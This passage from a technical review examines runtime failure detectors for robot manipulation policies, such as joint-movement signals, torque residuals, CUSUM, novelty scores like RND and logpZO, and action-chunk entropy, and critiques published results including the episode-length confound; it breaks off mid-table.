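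Any of these claims can stop being true after an update. *Physical AI* argues that engineers validate a particular combination of policy, controller settings, firmware and calibration, and that changing one part can invalidate the evidence for the whole. A monitor that reads a policy's internal features is especially sensitive to updates because retraining the policy changes those features. The old threshold may then no longer separate good rollouts from bad ones, even if the new policy performs better.

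## Monitors that watch movement, force and time

The monitors that need the least computation use signals that most robot arms already produce: joint commands, motor torque and the time since the rollout began. Gupta (2026) reports in *How VLAs Fail Differently* that a set of movement checks takes about 13 microseconds per step. These signals also keep their meaning when engineers retrain the policy. However, these monitors can miss failures in which the robot moves smoothly, slowly and normally.

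### Signals from joint movement

Let *a*ₜ be the commanded position of one joint at step *t*, *d*ₜ = *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁ the change since the previous step, and Δ*t* the length of a step. The common signals are simple functions of these quantities.

| Signal | Calculation | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint limit | *a*ₜ lies outside the allowed range | Commands the arm cannot or should not follow |
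| Velocity limit | Size of *d*ₜ / Δ*t* exceeds a maximum | Fast movement |
| Jerk | (*d*ₜ − 2*d*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ₋₂) / Δ*t*³ | Sudden changes in acceleration |
| Direction reversal rate | Share of steps at which *d*ₜ and *d*ₜ₋₁ have opposite signs | Back-and-forth movement |
| Stall | Number of steps in a row with *d*ₜ close to zero | An arm that has stopped making progress |
| Elapsed time | *t* exceeds a limit | Rollouts that take too long |

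Suppose one joint moves through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees, and another through 0, 2, 4, 2, 4 and 2. Both move 2 degrees per step, so a velocity limit can't distinguish them and a stall detector flags neither. But the second joint reverses direction at three of the four steps where it could. Its jerk, leaving out the division by Δ*t*³, takes the values −4, 8 and −8, while the first joint's is always zero.

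That division makes jerk sensitive to noise in measured positions. At 20 steps a second, an error of 0.1 degrees in one reading can change the calculated jerk by 2,400 degrees per second cubed. Papers also use "jerk" loosely. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests an "action-jerk" monitor that averages the size of the change between consecutive commands over the last 16 steps, and describes it as a heuristic, not physical jerk.

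A monitor can use limits to correct commands as well as to raise alarms. Gupta's toolkit, SafeContract, moves each command into the joint's allowed range, reduces it to the velocity limit, and then checks the range again because the second correction can push the command back outside. Gupta found that a common hand-set velocity limit would have altered a significant fraction of the expert's actions, so SafeContract takes its limits from demonstrations and sets each joint's velocity limit at the 99th percentile of the changes in them. A velocity limit can make a collision less violent even though it doesn't predict whether the task will succeed.

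### Joint torque and collisions

Collision detection from joint torque is much older than VLAs. *Collision detection and safe reaction with the DLR-III lightweight manipulator arm* (De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2006) addresses the problem of an arm that shares its workspace with people and may hit someone with any part of its length. The method uses the arm's energy and momentum and needs only the robot's internal sensors.

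The principle is to predict how the arm should move, given the torque its motors supply, and to attribute any difference to an outside force. A direct comparison needs the acceleration of each joint, which is noisy when a computer derives it from position readings. The usual method avoids this by tracking momentum *p*, the arm's inertia multiplied by its joint velocities. With τ for the torque that should be changing the momentum according to the model, after gravity, friction and the motion of the other joints, the residual *r* is

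*r*(*t*) = *K* × [*p*(*t*) − *p*(0) − ∫(τ + *r*) d*s*]

where the integral runs from 0 to *t*. If the model is accurate, *r* follows the external torque with a short delay. With a gain *K* of 50 per second, it covers 63% of a sudden change in 20 milliseconds.

Suppose a single joint has an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² and turns at 1 radian per second, so its momentum is 0.5. Over the next tenth of a second, the motor supplies 2 newton-metres more than gravity and friction take up, which should raise the momentum to 0.7. If the joint then turns at only 1.2 radians per second, its momentum is 0.6. Losing 0.1 in a tenth of a second takes an average opposing torque of 1 newton-metre, which a push of 2 newtons half a metre from the joint would produce. The sign of the residual shows the direction of the push.

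*Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) followed this with collision tests between a lightweight arm and people. By 2017 there was enough work for a long survey, *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017). *Collision Detection, Identification, and Localization on the DLR SARA Robot* (Iskandar, Eiberger and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has added force-torque sensors and can locate several contacts at once.

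The residual requires a model of the arm but no description of a goal, so it is about as task-agnostic as a velocity limit. It has the same weakness, because it cannot distinguish the deliberate push of an arm driving in a screw from an accidental one. Even picking up a full mug produces a residual unless the model accounts for the extra weight.

### Turning weak evidence into one alarm

One unusual step means little, since normal rollouts contain some too. The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence over time:

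*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if the current step is unusual and 0 otherwise, and *k* is an allowance that the rule subtracts at every step. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a level *h*. Suppose 5% of steps in normal rollouts count as unusual, *k* is 0.2 and *h* is 2.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual? | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
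| *S* | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The unusual movement at step 2 has no lasting effect, because *S* is back at zero by step 6. Three unusual steps out of four then push *S* over 2, and the alarm goes off at step 10. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, which requires the score to stay above a threshold for a fixed number of consecutive frames. With that number set to three, this rule would raise no alarm in this run, because step 9 looked normal.

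Gupta's version sets the allowance *k* equal to the share of normal steps that count as unusual, here 0.05. The sum then does not tend to fall during normal work, so random fluctuations accumulate. If unusual steps occur independently, the first false alarm comes after about 120 steps on average, or 6 seconds at 20 actions a second. With *k* at 0.2, it comes after about 2,000 steps. A higher *h* would also make false alarms rarer, but it would delay real alarms. Gupta gives no value for *h* and no measured false-alarm rate or detection time for CUSUM, so the results below cover only the movement signals and do not test the CUSUM rule. *CUSP* (2026) applies CUSUM to hazard alarms for off-road robots.

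### Gupta's comparison of three policies

Gupta measured how well seven movement signals separate failed from successful rollouts of three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a T-shaped block onto a target (the PushT task), and ACT passed a cube between the two arms of a 14-joint ALOHA robot. VQ-BeT chooses its movements from a learned set of discrete codes, Diffusion Policy refines random noise into an action chunk, and ACT outputs a chunk of continuous positions directly. None of these policies takes a written instruction, so they are not VLAs in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

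Without correction of their commands, VQ-BeT succeeded in 56.5% of 200 rollouts, Diffusion Policy in 58% of 200, and ACT in 62% of 50. Gupta computed AUROC on 100 rollouts for each PushT policy and on 50 for ACT.

| Signal | VQ-BeT (PushT) | Diffusion Policy (PushT) | ACT (ALOHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Total variation (summed size of all changes) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
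| Momentum coherence (similarity of direction between steps) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Spectral energy ratio (share of slow movement) | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stall rate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Reversal rate ranked first for all three policies. Gupta interprets repeated changes of direction as a sign that the policy is hesitating instead of making progress. Jerk worked well only for VQ-BeT, perhaps because jumps between codes make its movements abrupt, whereas Diffusion Policy's refinement makes its movements smoother. Velocity violations were slightly more common in Diffusion Policy's successes than in its failures, which Gupta attributes to larger and more confident movements when the policy is doing well.

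The velocity result matters because Gupta describes velocity checks as the most common safety mechanism in the code people use to run such policies. Most of ACT's failures were plausible movements that didn't move the cube where it should go, so the absence of a velocity alarm is no evidence that the task is going well.

The broader conclusions are weaker. Gupta calls reversal rate "a universal failure predictor" but also writes that "No single monitor works universally". The data support a narrower claim, that reversal rate was the best of seven signals for three policies, each on one task. Gupta also divides policies into discrete and continuous families with different signs of failure, but ACT, in the continuous family, has nearly the same spectral score as VQ-BeT, in the discrete one. The paper treats an AUROC of 0.69 as intermediate for ACT's jerk but "non-predictive" for VQ-BeT's velocity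 violations. Only ACT ran on ALOHA, so, as Gupta acknowledges, differences between architectures are confounded with differences between tasks.

The definition of the winning signal is also unclear. Gupta defines a reversal as a change in the sign of the action, but PushT actions are positions between 0 and 512, which never change sign, so the calculation presumably uses the change from one action to the next.

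The samples are small, and the 95% interval for ACT's reversal rate runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Correcting the commands lowered success by 1 point for Diffusion Policy, 2 for VQ-BeT and 6 for ACT. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with 50 rollouts per condition, the data for ACT are compatible with a real loss of about 25 points. Gupta, the sole author, ran all the experiments in simulation and recommends tests on real robots before anyone relies on the results.

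Perhaps the most important limit is that every signal covers the whole rollout, so its accuracy may come from movements after the failure. If a robot fails at step 50 and twitches until step 300, its reversal rate mostly reflects the twitching. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect failures earlier with a learned probe on the policy's actions.

### Episode length and the elapsed-time baseline

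In many simulated benchmarks, a rollout stops as soon as the task succeeds, while a failed one continues to the time limit. Because of this episode-length confound, any measure that grows with the length of a rollout separates failures from successes, even if it contains no information about what went wrong.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested OpenVLA-oft on simulated tabletop tasks. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 action chunks and failed ones took 28. The number of chunks alone distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. They then scored four failure signals twice, first over the whole rollout and then over the first five chunks, which every rollout reached.

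| Signal | Whole rollout | First five chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in actions when the instruction is reworded | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Change in actions when the image is slightly altered | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Change in actions when noise enters the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Inconsistency between successive chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 |

A signal that looked perfect over the whole rollout could not be distinguished from chance over the first five chunks. The second column is imprecise because only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, and Li and colleagues treat it as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the signals are useless. The first column is misleading regardless of that imprecision.

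Even random noise can detect failures better than chance when failed rollouts last longer. Suppose a monitor draws a random number at each chunk and uses the highest as its score. A failed rollout gets 28 draws and a successful one gets 13, so the highest of all 41 comes from the failed rollout with probability 28/41. The monitor therefore has an AUROC of 0.68 without observing the robot. A signal that drifts upwards over time would do even better.

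Stall detectors are especially prone to this problem. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal et al.) tested one that counts the chunks since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between chunks. Its AUROC was 0.979 over the whole rollout but 0.637 over an early window chosen for each task. All 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit, so the step count again had an AUROC of 1.000.

Gupta reports no such baseline. The confound is less direct for reversal rate than for total variation, because a rate doesn't grow with time as a sum does. But if successful PushT rollouts stopped early, the failed ones included long periods of small corrections near the target, which could raise the reversal rate without giving any early warning. Scoring the same signals over the first 50 steps would show how much of the 0.93 remains.

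A short fixed window removes the confound but can't test late warnings. Li and colleagues therefore also compare, at each chunk, only the rollouts that are still running. At chunk 12, for instance, a success that ended at chunk 10 is excluded, and all the remaining rollouts have run for the same length. On a harder version of the tasks with 51 failures, sensitivity to rewording had an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first chunk to the seventh, while the other signals were at chance. By chunk 12, sensitivity to noise and inconsistency between chunks had reached 0.70 to 0.79. The successes still running by then are unusually slow, so this comparison is harder than one using a random sample.

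Whether a timeout is a real failure also varies. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), 3,500 rollouts of policies in learned simulators received extra time after reaching the limit, and only 17 succeeded. In some of the benchmarks used for *SAFE*, however, human annotators saw no failure until the last moment, which suggests that the robot was on track and ran out of time. Gupta's 58% success rate for Diffusion Policy, against a published 87.4%, was measured with a limit of 300 steps instead of 1,000 and a stricter test of success. A stall or reversal detector can't be expected to predict a failure caused only by the choice of time limit.

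### A clock as a monitor

A clock can be a good monitor in its own right. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, set its limit with the formula

*T* = max(100, 1.2 × *p*₇₅), rounded down

where *p*₇₅ is the step by which three quarters of successful training rollouts have finished. For a task in which a simulated robot hits a block with a hammer, *T* was 148 steps. Their stall monitor waits until *T* as well, and then raises an alarm when the arm's movement collapses. Over four tasks it missed none of 208 failures and interrupted 18% of the successes, though the rate ranged from 3% on one task to 37% on another.

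Those figures give a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which is excellent for a detector. But when the response was to move the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier, the simple clock did just as well as the stall monitor. On the hammer task, success rose by 15.3 percentage points with the clock and by 14.9 with the stall monitor. On the other three tasks, retreating showed no reliable gain. Judged by the five questions about task-agnostic monitors, even the clock needs data from the task, because a sensible time limit depends on how long the task takes.

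A clock also did better than a stall detector when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot was worthwhile. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful rollout. On their main test of OpenVLA-oft, 13.7% of rollouts failed. The stall detector caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 of 220 on average, so a catch saved an average of 87 steps, worth about 0.09. An unnecessary reset added a penalty of about 1.24, nearly 14 times as much. The detector would therefore reduce the total penalty only if it interrupted fewer than about 1% of successful rollouts, but it interrupted 7.25%.

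Compared with never intervening, the stall detector added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task. Stopping every rollout at step 168 added 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even a detector that identified every failure immediately would do worse than never intervening if it interrupted more than about 3% of successes. These results depend on the consequences of failure. In this simulation a failed rollout only wastes time, so the calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing a broken glass or an injured finger.

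### Force and torque in three industrial tasks

A fixed torque threshold doesn't work when a task involves deliberate contact, but a monitor can learn what normal contact looks like. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) tested one method on three tasks with real robots: inserting a plug into an electric stove, controlled by a diffusion policy; driving screws into a battery housing, using fixed positions; and polishing aluminium castings, using a force controller.

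The monitor used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. The input was a short window of forces, positions and velocities at the tool, recorded 500 times a second, plus the gripper's position for the plug. The network was trained only on normal runs, so a large reconstruction error suggests something unfamiliar. Each signal's threshold was its largest error in normal runs kept out of training, and the robot stopped when any signal's error exceeded its threshold.

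The data consisted of 20 normal runs for the plug, 140 for the screws and 30 for polishing, plus 40 to 50 runs per task in which the researchers caused a failure. For the plug, using 2 normal runs gave an AUROC of 0.73, 5 gave 0.85, 10 gave 0.86 and all 20 gave 0.78. The researchers suggest that the AUROC fell because the extra runs made normal behaviour more varied. A few good runs may therefore be enough for a repetitive task, though the fall could also reflect the quality of particular runs.

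| Task | Failure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plug | Person pushes the robot | 1.00 |
| Plug | No plug, or the wrong object, in the gripper | 0.99 |
| Plug | Misaligned plug | 0.98 |
| Plug | Wrong connector | 0.98 |
| Plug | Stove out of position | 0.78 |
| Screws | Screwdriver misses the hole | 0.97 |
| Screws | Blocked hole | 0.96 |
| Screws | No thread in the hole | 0.84 |
| Screws | No screw | 0.52 |
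| Polishing | Person pushes the robot | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Obstacle that simulates a defect | 0.71 |
| Polishing | Part out of position | 0.37 |
| Polishing | Surface still rough | 0.27 |
| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 |

The abstract reports AUROC above 0.96 for failures in the plug and screw tasks, but only some of those failures reached that score. A missing screw is harder to detect because the forces and speeds it produces also occur in normal runs, only at other times, and the network scores each window without information about when it occurred. A missing plug could probably be detected from the gripper's position, but the screw monitor didn't have that input.

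Polishing normally produces large and variable forces. The range of force averaged 28 newtons in normal runs and also when the surface was rough or the part was out of position, so these subtle faults could not be distinguished from ordinary variation. Only the severe disturbance, a push from a person, stood out clearly, raising the average to 36 newtons.

Three of the polishing scores are well below 0.5, which means the network reconstructed the faulty runs better than the normal ones. Reversing the score for sandpaper would give 0.86, but nobody would know to reverse it without examples of the failure. Grambow and colleagues also propose that the robot treat a part as finished once the reconstruction error falls below a threshold, but with an AUROC of 0.27 for rough surfaces, the error is a poor guide for this.

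Average detection delays ranged from 0 to 182 milliseconds, short enough to stop many slow contact tasks before they cause damage. However, those delays come from thresholds tuned on each type of failure, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have. The zero delays for three polishing failures are also suspect, because their AUROC is below chance and the alarm was probably already on when the labelled failure began.

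The thresholds set from normal runs performed much worse than expected from the AUROC figures. For a misaligned plug, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, was 0.72 despite an AUROC of 0.98. For a stove out of position, the F1 score was 0.21. In live use, small changes in the arm's starting position also set off false alarms.

Adding the time since the start of the task to the network's input helped here as well, and gave the best result for the stove out of position. In that case, a one-second window worked far better than shorter ones, which scored below 0.4. The same method ran on all three tasks, but each task needed its own trained network and thresholds.

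## Monitors that detect unfamiliar scenes and inconsistent actions

The force monitor for plugs and screws learned only from normal runs. Novelty detectors that use camera images or the policy's planned actions also learn only from normal runs. All of these monitors assume that failing rollouts look different from successful ones, which is only partly true.

### Mahalanobis distance

A policy network turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features. A simple novelty score is the straight-line distance between the current features and their normal average, but this ignores how features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for it. With *μ* for the normal average and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together, the squared distance of a feature vector *x* is

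*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Suppose a robot is lifting a mug, and the two features are the height of the gripper and the height of the mug, scaled so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

*D*² = (*x*₁² − 1.6 *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / 0.36

At (1, 1), the gripper and mug are both higher than average, and *D*² is 0.4 / 0.36, or 1.1. At (1, −1), the gripper is higher than average and the mug is lower, and *D*² is 3.6 / 0.36, or 10. Both points are a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the average, but only (1, −1) is unusual, and it probably means the mug has slipped out of the gripper.

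Real models have far more features, and those features have no such plain meaning. *VLA-FAIL* applies the distance to the features just before a VLA's last layer. The VLA computes one set of features for each action in a chunk, so the method uses a separate average and covariance for each position in the chunk. The largest distance is the score. Many VLAs start each chunk from random noise, which changes the features even when the scene stays the same, so the method always computes them from one fixed noise sample. This part of the monitor computes its averages from the demonstrations used to fine-tune the VLA, which a company that buys a finished policy may not have.

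### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network keeps its random initial weights, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. The failure score is the difference between the two networks' outputs.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, so the predictor tends to match them only for observations similar to its training observations. In an invented example, the target outputs 0.70 for a familiar view of the mug and the predictor outputs 0.68, a difference of 0.02. For a mug lying on its side, the target outputs −1.20 and the predictor outputs 0.30, a difference of 1.50. However, the difference can be small even for an unfamiliar observation if the predictor happens to generalise to it.

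In 2025, Römer, Kobras and colleagues used RND as one half of a monitor called FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. The RND networks receive the policy's encoding of the camera image instead of the raw image, which makes the learning problem smaller. The team trained the predictor on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

### Density scores and logpZO

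A density score estimates how probable an observation would be among successful rollouts. Xu and colleagues compared several scores, including a new one called logpZO, within a framework called FAIL-Detect. For logpZO, they train a network to gradually transform observations from successful rollouts into random noise with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. During a rollout, the network transforms the current observation, and the score is the squared length of the resulting vector. An unfamiliar observation usually ends up further from the centre of the distribution than a familiar one, so it gets a higher score.

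An exact probability density would also depend on how much the transformation stretches or compresses space around the observation. This is hard to estimate with hundreds of features, so logpZO leaves it out. Its score is therefore a proxy for the density, and a low score doesn't prove that an observation was common in training.

The choice between these three formulas seems to matter less than the choice of features. *VLA-FAIL* compares all three on the same features, using two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks. It scores them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR), where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures caught. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores the failure rate. With X-VLA, the average scores were 0.91 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.92 for RND and 0.90 for logpZO. With π0.5, they were 0.72, 0.73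 and 0.76, in the same order. RND's score with π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when the noise behind the features varied instead of staying fixed.

### Entropy of sampled action chunks

Many policies sample action chunks from a distribution, so they can output different chunks for the same observation. If the samples differ widely, the policy may have no good plan. FIPER's second signal, action-chunk entropy, measures this variation.

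The monitor samples a batch of chunks and divides the space around the gripper into cells. For each future moment, it counts how many of the sampled positions fall into each cell. The entropy for that moment is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all occupied cells, where *p* is the share of positions in a cell. The monitor then adds up the entropies of all the moments in the chunk.

Suppose there is a vase between the gripper and the mug, and the policy samples eight chunks.

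| Sampled positions at one moment | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All eight in one cell | 0 bits |
| Four in a cell left of the vase, four in a cell right of it | 1 bit |
| Each in a different cell | 3 bits |

Variance would be a poor substitute for entropy because it is large when half the samples go left and half go right, even though both routes may be good and human demonstrators may have used both. Entropy stays low as long as the samples form a few tight groups.

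The drawback is that drawing many samples takes more computation. Römer and colleagues describe the extra computation as small for their policies, but a VLA is much larger than those policies. *VLA-FAIL* computed entropy from recordings because, with 32 samples per step, it was too slow to run live in the tests.

### Disagreement between successive chunks

A policy that keeps changing its plan may also be failing. Successive action chunks overlap, so a monitor can detect these changes by comparing the old and new predictions for the same timesteps. *VLA-FAIL* divides the average difference between them by the range of the new predictions, because a difference of 1 centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one.

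For example, suppose the old chunk puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three time steps, and the new chunk puts it at 10, 11 and 12. The average difference is 1 centimetre and the new chunk's range is 2, so the disagreement is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. If the old chunk contains 10, 20 and 30 and the new one 10, 21 and 32, the average difference is still 1 centimetre, but the range is 22, so the disagreement is about 0.05. The monitor then smooths the result by giving each new value a weight of one tenth, so a single change of plan has little effect but repeated changes raise the score.

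This needs no extra samples, but it doesn't work if the robot executes each chunk to the end before predicting another. STAC, the consistency check in Sentinel, compares whole sets of sampled chunks instead. In Xu and colleagues' implementation, it took 256 samples and 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. STAC can also give a high score when nothing is wrong. Before the robot commits to one side of the vase, some sampled chunks pass it on the left and others on the right. Afterwards they all pass on the same side, so the two sets differ.

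### Accuracy, timing and latency

The table summarises the main tests of the three methods. The accuracy figures are based on different measures and tasks, so they don't show which method is best.

| | FAIL-Detect | FIPER | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4 simulated, 2 real | 3 simulated, 2 real | 6 real, plus the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus |
| Test rollouts | Up to 2,000 per simulated condition, 20 or 50 per real one | 300 to 800 per simulated task, 20 per real one | About 80 per real task |
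| Accuracy | Balanced accuracy of about 75% simulated, 74% real | Balanced accuracy of 78% | AUCPR of 0.94 with X-VLA, 0.77 with π0.5 (real tasks) |
| First alarm in failed rollouts | Usually before an average success would have ended | 30% of the maximum length | Earlier than with chunk disagreement alone for X-VLA, but not for π0.5 (LIBERO-Plus) |
| Computing time | 33 to 40 milliseconds per step for logpZO | Several sampled chunks per step | 1 to 3 milliseconds added |

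FAIL-Detect's simulated tasks included placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. In the real-robot tasks, two arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. logpZO was the best score in 10 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 5 of 12 on real robots. The 75% and 74% seem to be averages of the best score in each case, so a team that has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower figures.

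Some individual results were much worse than these averages. In one condition, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the nut task, and the policy still succeeded in 63% of rollouts. They tested RND at ten threshold settings, using a weighted accuracy that, in this condition, gave 63% of the weight to catching failures. RND never scored above 0.48, while a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.63.

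FIPER's advantage over earlier methods comes mostly from its smallest tests.

| Task | Test rollouts | FIPER's balanced accuracy | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push blocks into matching boxes | 400 | 0.66 | 0.67 (logpZO) |
| Stack blocks | 800 | 0.73 | 0.75 (clustering of features) |
| Push a T-shaped block | 300 | 0.71 | 0.71 (STAC) |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel | 20 | 0.85 | 0.67 (STAC) |
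| Push a chair under a table | 20 | 0.96 | 0.92 (logpZO) |

Simulation accounted for 1,500 of the 1,540 test rollouts. On each simulated task, at least one earlier method matched or slightly beat FIPER, but none did so on all of them. FIPER's average of 0.78 is well above the 0.69 of the next best method, logpZO. FIPER also raised the alarm earlier than logpZO and STAC on the tasks where they matched it. The pretzel result is imprecise because each of the 20 rollouts changes the balanced accuracy by 0.05. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because Römer and colleagues chose the scoring window length and threshold type for FIPER and its competitors using results from these same tasks.

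The timing of FIPER's alarms also depends on the policy and settings. With missed failures counted as 100%, its first alarm came on average about 36% of the way through a run in these tests, compared with 81% in *ReAP*'s tests with OpenVLA.

### Requiring both signals or either one

FIPER raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the sampled actions are scattered. Each signal also occurs in successful rollouts. A new tablecloth may raise the RND score while the sampled actions still agree, and the actions may scatter briefly in a familiar scene because human demonstrators handled it in different ways. Requiring both signals avoids a false alarm in either case.

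Römer and colleagues compared this rule with one that raises an alarm when either signal exceeds its threshold. The sensitive threshold in the table varies with time, and the strict one is constant.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Sensitive | 92% | 65% | 30% |
| Either signal | Sensitive | 100% | 5% | 2% |
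| Both signals | Strict | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either signal | Strict | 93% | 43% | 20% |

With the sensitive threshold, the either-signal rule was useless because it interrupted almost every rollout immediately. Requiring both signals still caught 92% of failures, which suggests that the two signals usually occur together when these policies fail. But it interrupted 35% of successful rollouts. At these rates, if a robot succeeds in 95% of attempts, only about one alarm in eight would indicate a real failure. Ordinary use might produce fewer false alarms, because the test rollouts included many deliberately altered scenes.

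*VLA-FAIL* uses the opposite rule and raises an alarm when either the feature distance or the chunk disagreement is too high. The rationale is that the two scores catch different failures. Chunk disagreement is high when the robot moves jerkily, whereas feature distance works better when the policy smoothly repeats the same unsuccessful action. The table gives the average AUCPR over the six real tasks.

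| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Chunk disagreement | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Either of these two | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 |

On average, the combination was no more accurate than chunk disagreement alone, and with π0.5 it was less accurate. On a kitchen task with π0.5, disagreement scored 0.99, feature distance 0.62 and the combination 0.74, so adding the weaker signal lowered the score. The combination did give earlier warning with X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus. STAC came last with X-VLA but second with π0.5, so a monitor's score can depend heavily on the policy.

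The better rule depends on the consequences of each error. For a robot that sorts laundry, frequent interruptions may be worse than a missed failure. Römer and colleagues suggest the either-signal rule, but with the strict threshold, for robots that could injure people or damage expensive objects.

### Harmless changes and familiar failures

FIPER's simulated tests make it possible to check directly the assumption that unfamiliar scenes lead to failure. The researchers kept the training set-up in some rollouts and changed it in others, for example by altering the size of the blocks. An ideal detector of altered set-ups would raise an alarm in every altered rollout and in no other.

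In the task with blocks and matching boxes, 129 of the 300 altered rollouts (43%) failed, as did 11 of the 100 unaltered ones. The ideal detector would catch 129 of the 140 failures but leave only 89 of the 260 successes unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. The table shows the same calculation for the other two tasks, alongside the measured accuracy of RND alone and of FIPER.

| Task | Unaltered set-ups that failed | Altered set-ups that succeeded | Ideal detector of altered set-ups | RND alone | FIPER |
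|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks into boxes | 11% | 57% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 40% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| T-shaped block | 60% | 29% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

A detector that recognised altered set-ups perfectly would therefore do only a little better than guessing. RND can do better than this detector, as it did in stacking, because it also responds to unfamiliar situations that arise during a rollout, such as a block in the wrong place. It did slightly worse on the other two tasks. The signal from the policy's actions accounts for most of FIPER's advantage on the T-shaped block, where entropy alone also scored 0.71.

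Harmless changes to a scene caused severe false-alarm problems on real robots. For the spill task, Xu and colleagues replaced the white and grey towels used in training with a green one. For the folding task, they started with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it. The policy still succeeded in 40% of 50 rollouts with the green towel and 58% of 50 with the crumpled one, but with thresholds set on the familiar scenes, some of the scores flagged every rollout as a failure. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and might deserve to count as failures. Counting them that way may be reasonable for some applications, but it changes what the monitor is supposed to detect. Thresholds set on the new scenes worked better, but required 14 to 17 successful rollouts in each scene.

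Failures in familiar scenes are harder to predict. In the pretzel task, Römer and colleagues sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis before the robot started. The first image looked normal, and the problem became visible only when the robot put down one end and the rope sprang back.

A slipping grasp also starts from a familiar scene. In examples from Xu and colleagues, logpZO rises sharply when the nut slips out of the gripper and when both arms drop the hammer. But they also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images. A monitor that relies on such information could miss an object that slides while the gripper barely moves. *VLA-FAIL* acknowledges another gap, since a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction may produce normal features and consistent actions.

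### Adding the instruction to the novelty score

One way to make the score more relevant is to measure novelty relative to the instruction. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, do this in four steps:

1. On the real robot, a VLM reads the instruction, names the relevant objects and draws a box around each in the first image.
2. SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video, follows them, and the monitor samples points inside the outlines.
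3. A network transforms recent positions of these points into Gaussian noise, much as in logpZO. It also receives the robot's joint, gripper and hand positions and a vector that stands for the task, and the noise is centred on that vector.
4. The failure score is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability of the points, given the robot's state and the task.

For the task "put the blue ball into the open drawer", the monitor tracks only the ball and the drawer. A new tablecloth therefore shouldn't affect the score as long as SAM2 can still outline the ball. This should reduce false alarms from harmless changes, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure that. They tested the detection of abnormal movements.

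Their simulated benchmark has three types of anomaly: the gripper stays open when it should grasp, the object slips because the gripper has lost its friction, or the robot takes a book to the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. The AUROC values in the table measure how well individual moments before the anomaly are distinguished from those after it, so they are not comparable with values for whole rollouts.

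| Anomaly | RC-NF | RC-NF without the task vector | FAIL-Detect | GPT-5 as a VLM judge |
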